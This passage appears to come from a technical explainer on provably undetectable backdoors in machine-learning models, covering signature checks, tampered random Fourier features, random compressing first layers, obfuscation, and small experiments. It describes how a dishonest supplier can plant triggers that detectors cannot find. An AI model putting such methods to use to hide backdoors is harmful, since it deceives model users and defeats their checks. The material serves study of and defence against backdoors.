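Further training usually doesn't remove the check either. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes a weight only if a small change to it would affect the output on the training examples. None of those examples has a valid signature, so the check stays off and training doesn't change its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues can also protect a whole network this way, by running three copies and taking a majority vote. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, so it never changes the result, but the protected network is about three times as large.

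Later work also uses a visible check that outsiders can't trigger. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applies signatures to image classifiers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 method by Draguns and others that builds cryptographic functions into the weights of a language model. Nobody without the key can efficiently find a trigger, even with access to the weights, but the method does not make the backdoor white-box undetectable.

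Goldwasser and colleagues considered hiding the signature check with obfuscation, but concluded that iO's guarantee was too weak on its own. They left open whether a backdoor could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Kalavasis and colleagues later achieved both by adding a PRG, but only for models that the honest supplier also obfuscates.

### Tampering with the random numbers

The other method from 2022 is white-box undetectable without obfuscation. It applies to random Fourier features, a learning method that Rahimi and Recht published in 2007. The model has one hidden layer, and each unit in it computes

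cos(2π(g·x + b)),

where x is the input, g is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, b is a random shift, and g·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training doesn't change g or b. It only chooses how much weight to give each unit in the final decision.

A dishonest supplier picks a secret list k and draws every g so that g·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input then shifts the angle in each cosine by almost exactly an odd number of half-turns, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, if g·x + b is 0.1 and g·k is 3.5, the unit's output changes from 0.81 to −0.81. Since every unit changes sign, so does their weighted sum, and the model reverses its decision.

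To detect the tampering, the bank would have to notice that all the lists g line up with some unknown k. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this is as hard as a continuous version of LWE, which is at least as hard as well-studied lattice problems. The guarantee holds even if the bank has the training data and all the random numbers the supplier used.

The backdoored model has exactly as many weights as the honest one and runs at the same speed. People might also use the honest model in practice, since an existing training method produces it without obfuscation or padding.

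The key k can be sparse, so a triggered input differs from the original in only a few places. If the input has 10,000 numbers, the supplier could choose a key that changes only 100 of them. But a sparser key makes the lattice problem smaller and therefore easier to solve.

This backdoor is easy to copy, because a customer can subtract the original application from the altered one to get k, then add k to a friend's application. It can only reverse decisions, so adding k to an application that would have been approved gets it refused.

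The bank can prevent the attack by controlling the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank provide them, or that several servers generate them together, which is safe as long as one server is honest. Without such a step, the supplier can plant the backdoor while running the right training program on the right data, so even a cryptographic proof that it did so wouldn't help.

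### Towards deeper networks

Random Fourier features are much simpler than modern networks. Goldwasser and colleagues also covered networks of random ReLU units, but these too have only one hidden layer. Ankur Moitra, who co-wrote *Spoofing Generalization*, told Quanta Magazine (*In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*) that he hoped the work would be "a steppingstone toward deeper and more complicated models".

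Undetectability is harder to prove for a fully trained network, because nobody knows the probability distribution of its weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* adds random noise to an existing image classifier and compares the backdoored model with that noisy version. Eggen and colleagues object that training wouldn't produce a model like the noisy version. In the experiments, the backdoor also lowered accuracy by up to about 9 percentage points, and a customer who knew the original accuracy could notice the drop. Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial comparison in their own method, but they only conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable.

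Bogdanov and colleagues' proof covers deep networks whose first layer is still random. That layer multiplies an input of n numbers by an m × n matrix A, whose entries are drawn independently from a normal distribution. Because m is much smaller than n, the layer compresses its input. Training never changes A, but it can change every later layer.

The backdoor consists of pairs of very different inputs that the model treats as almost the same. This matters most for embedding models, which turn an image or a document into a list of numbers so that similar items get similar lists. A search engine might use one to find near-duplicates, and the backdoor would make it match two images that a person can easily tell apart.

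### Choosing the key before the matrix

The supplier starts by choosing a key z, a random list of n entries that are each +1 or −1. It then draws the rows of A at random, subject to the condition that each row multiplied by z gives a number very close to zero. To trigger the backdoor, the supplier adds z to an input x:

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax.

Every input number has changed by 1, but the first layer's output has hardly changed, and later layers see only that output.

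The dot product of the row (0.52, −0.31, 1.20, 0.37) and the key (+1, −1, −1, +1) is 0.52 + 0.31 − 1.20 + 0.37 = 0. Adding the key to the input (10, 20, 30, 40) gives (11, 19, 29, 41), and the row therefore maps both inputs to 49.8.

With four entries, anyone could find the key by trying all 16 patterns of signs. With 784 entries, the size of a small image, there are 2^784 patterns, which is too many to try. Choosing z first and then a matrix to match is easy, but finding a suitable z for a given matrix is very hard.

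An honestly generated matrix almost certainly has keys like this too. The proof covers keys that make each row's product about 2^(n/m) times smaller than usual. There are so many patterns of signs that a random matrix is likely to have some that work this well, although nobody knows what they are. The dishonest supplier has therefore only arranged to know a key to a weakness that honest models also have.

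### What "statistically close" means

The honest and backdoored matrices are still not distributed in exactly the same way, because the dishonest procedure is more likely to pick a matrix with more keys. Suppose half of matrices had 90 keys and half had 110. An honest supplier would pick a matrix with 110 keys 50 per cent of the time, but the dishonest procedure would pick one 55 per cent of the time.

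The difference of 5 percentage points is the total variation distance between the two procedures. Even a test with unlimited computing time can flag backdoored models at most 5 percentage points more often than honest ones. If the bank was equally likely to have either kind of model, it could guess which kind it had correctly at most 52.5 per cent of the time.

Bogdanov and colleagues proved that the number of keys varies little from one matrix to another, so the distance goes to zero as n/m and m grow. Apart from constant factors, it is at most about

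√((m/n) × log(n/m)).

For an image with a million pixels and a first layer with 1,000 outputs, this is about 8 per cent.

That is far from negligible in the cryptographic sense, and a simple test achieves part of it. The bank adds up the squares of all the entries of A. In this example, the total for an honest matrix averages 1 billion. Forcing every row to be almost perpendicular to z lowers the average by about 1,000, but the total typically varies by about 45,000 by chance. The test would therefore flag a backdoored matrix only about one percentage point more often than an honest one.

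A bank with one model would learn almost nothing from this. Someone with about 18,000 such models from the same supplier, each with its own key, could average the totals and see the difference clearly. If the distance were negligible, no feasible number of models would be enough.

### Why nobody else can find a pair

The backdoor would be of little use to the supplier if anyone could find similar pairs. Bogdanov and colleagues rule this out for inputs made of whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel values, provided that no later layer compresses its input or shrinks differences much more in some directions than in others. The network must also use leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative numbers by a small factor such as 0.01 instead of turning them into zero.

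Suppose someone finds two different inputs x₁ and x₂ with extremely close outputs. The later layers can't shrink a large difference that much, so Ax₁ and Ax₂ must also be close. The difference x₁ − x₂ is a list of fairly small whole numbers that A maps to almost zero. Finding such a list for a random matrix is as hard as a lattice problem, and no efficient algorithm can do it if LWE is hard.

The matrix in the backdoored model isn't quite random, and a distance of 8 per cent could in principle allow an attack that works 1 per cent of the time on backdoored models and never on honest ones. Bogdanov and colleagues rule this out with a stricter measure of closeness, Rényi divergence. It shows that an attack that works one time in 100 on backdoored matrices must work about one time in 10,000 on honest ones, and even that rate would contradict the lattice assumption.

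They call the advantage of knowing the key the backdoor's strength. It compares how close the supplier can bring two outputs with how close anyone else could. For a network with d layers, it is at least about

α^d × 2^(n/m) / (√n × m^(1/2+ε) × γ^(d−1)),

where α is the leaky ReLU factor, γ measures how unevenly the later layers stretch their inputs, and ε can be any small positive number. With a million inputs, 1,000 first-layer outputs, 32 layers, α = 0.01 and perfectly even layers, the strength is about 10^232.

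Most classifiers don't meet the conditions on later layers, because they reduce each input to a few scores, or to a single score in the case of a loan model. The supplier could still plant a key in such a model if its first layer were random, and the key would be just as hard to detect. But the proof that nobody else can find a matching pair would not apply.

### Experiments with clothing and small matrices

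Bogdanov and colleagues tried the method on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. Each picture has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and the random first layer reduces these to 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the resulting embeddings was right about 89 per cent of the time, while purely linear models reached at most 84 per cent. They also made the pictures greyer so that adding a scaled-up key wouldn't push any pixel beyond black or white, and this lowered accuracy to about 86.5 per cent. The backdoor could bring two pictures' embeddings orders of magnitude closer together than those of other pictures in the same category.

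The theorem gives no useful guarantee for a network this small. With n = 784 and m = 256, 2^(n/m) is only about 8, and the strength from the formula is well below 1, the minimum for a meaningful backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues didn't calculate the total variation distance for this model.

They also tested how hard it is to find a key, using single matrices with 100 columns. Three algorithms searched for a list of entries −1, 0 and +1 that the matrix would turn into nearly zero. The table shows how close to zero the planted key and the best of the three algorithms came:

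| Rows (m) | Planted key | Best algorithm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 | 190 million |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.09 | 350 million |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 | 390 million |

A standard test of whether numbers follow a normal distribution found nothing suspicious in any row of a backdoored matrix of the largest size.

These keys are much stronger than the theorem allows. For 100 columns, 2^(n/m) is about 1,000 with 10 rows and about 10 with 30 rows. An honest matrix almost never has a key hundreds of millions of times better than what the algorithms found, so a detector with unlimited time could search all possible keys and recognise the planted one. Bogdanov and colleagues think efficient detectors would still fail, but they haven't proved it. An efficient detector can succeed if the key is too strong. They found that LLL, a classic lattice algorithm, can recover the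 key from small matrices.

### What each method can hide

The four methods differ in which models they cover, what they hide, how well they hide it and how much they add to the model:

| Method | Models | Hidden behaviour | Undetectability | Added size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Any network that an honest supplier would also obfuscate | Any program the supplier chooses | White-box, against efficient detectors | None compared with a padded, obfuscated honest model; an estimated factor of 10²⁰ compared with the original |
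| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any | Any answer the supplier chooses | Black-box only | A small check |
| Random Fourier features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One hidden layer of random cosine units | Reversed decisions | White-box, against efficient detectors | None |
| Random first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Deep networks with a random, compressing first layer | Very different inputs with almost the same output | White-box, against all detectors, but with a small chance of detection that isn't negligible | None |

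White-box undetectability therefore doesn't have to make a model larger. The two methods that achieve it without enlarging the model both use random numbers that the model would contain even without a backdoor. The supplier only has to choose those numbers dishonestly. This limits what the backdoor can do. Adding the key to an input reverses the model's decision with one method and leaves the output almost unchanged with the other. The supplier can't use either method to make a language model alter academic records when it reads a code, because that takes a set of instructions, which have to be stored somewhere in the weights.

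Signatures allow a much wider choice of behaviour. The supplier could use a valid signature to switch on a second model. But the instructions and the check are then visible, and only obfuscation, of these methods, hides them.

The free methods also lack non-replicability, because in both of them the trigger is the same key added to every input.

### Whether something weaker than iO would do

Kalavasis and colleagues left open whether a cryptographic tool weaker than iO would be enough. A weaker tool is enough for some models and some hidden behaviour. The random Fourier features method assumes only that lattice problems are hard. Bogdanov and colleagues show, without any unproven assumption, that their backdoor is hard to detect, and use LWE only to show that outsiders can't exploit it.

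It is still unknown whether a supplier can undetectably hide a program of its choice in an ordinary trained network without obfuscation. Some training procedures rule out a white-box undetectable backdoor. If a procedure uses no random numbers, the bank can rerun it on the same data and detect any change by comparing the weights. The honest model must therefore contain some randomness that can hide the backdoor. This randomness comes from random first layers in the methods that need no obfuscation, and from the obfuscator in the construction of Kalavasis and colleagues.

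Bogdanov and colleagues ask whether their approach could give the supplier other or stronger kinds of control, perhaps under new assumptions. Another possibility is a more specialised obfuscator, because the proof by Kalavasis and colleagues uses iO only to compare a network with the same network plus a check that can never pass. An obfuscator that worked just for such pairs would be enough. It might be easier to build than full iO, but it would still have to hide the check among all the network's gates.
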